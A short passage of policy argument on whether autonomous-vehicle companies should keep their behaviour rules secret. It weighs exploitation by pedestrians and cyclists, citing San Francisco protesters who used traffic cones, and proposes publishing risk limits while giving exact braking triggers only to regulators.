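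The concern is reasonable, but secrecy would do little to address it, because anyone who lives near a fleet can learn how it behaves by watching. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, without needing access to the companies' rules. A company also could not credibly remove the incentive, since that would require AVs that sometimes don't stop for people. Better crossings and penalties for deliberate obstruction are safer remedies.

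The objection applies more strongly to some details than to others. Someone who knew exactly how small a gap makes an AV brake could use that to force it to stop. Knowing that the AV limits a cyclist's risk to one in a million, or that it ranks cyclists' safety above comfort, would give them no comparable advantage. Companies could therefore publish their rankings, risk limits and results for each group, and disclose the exact braking triggers only to regulators and auditors.
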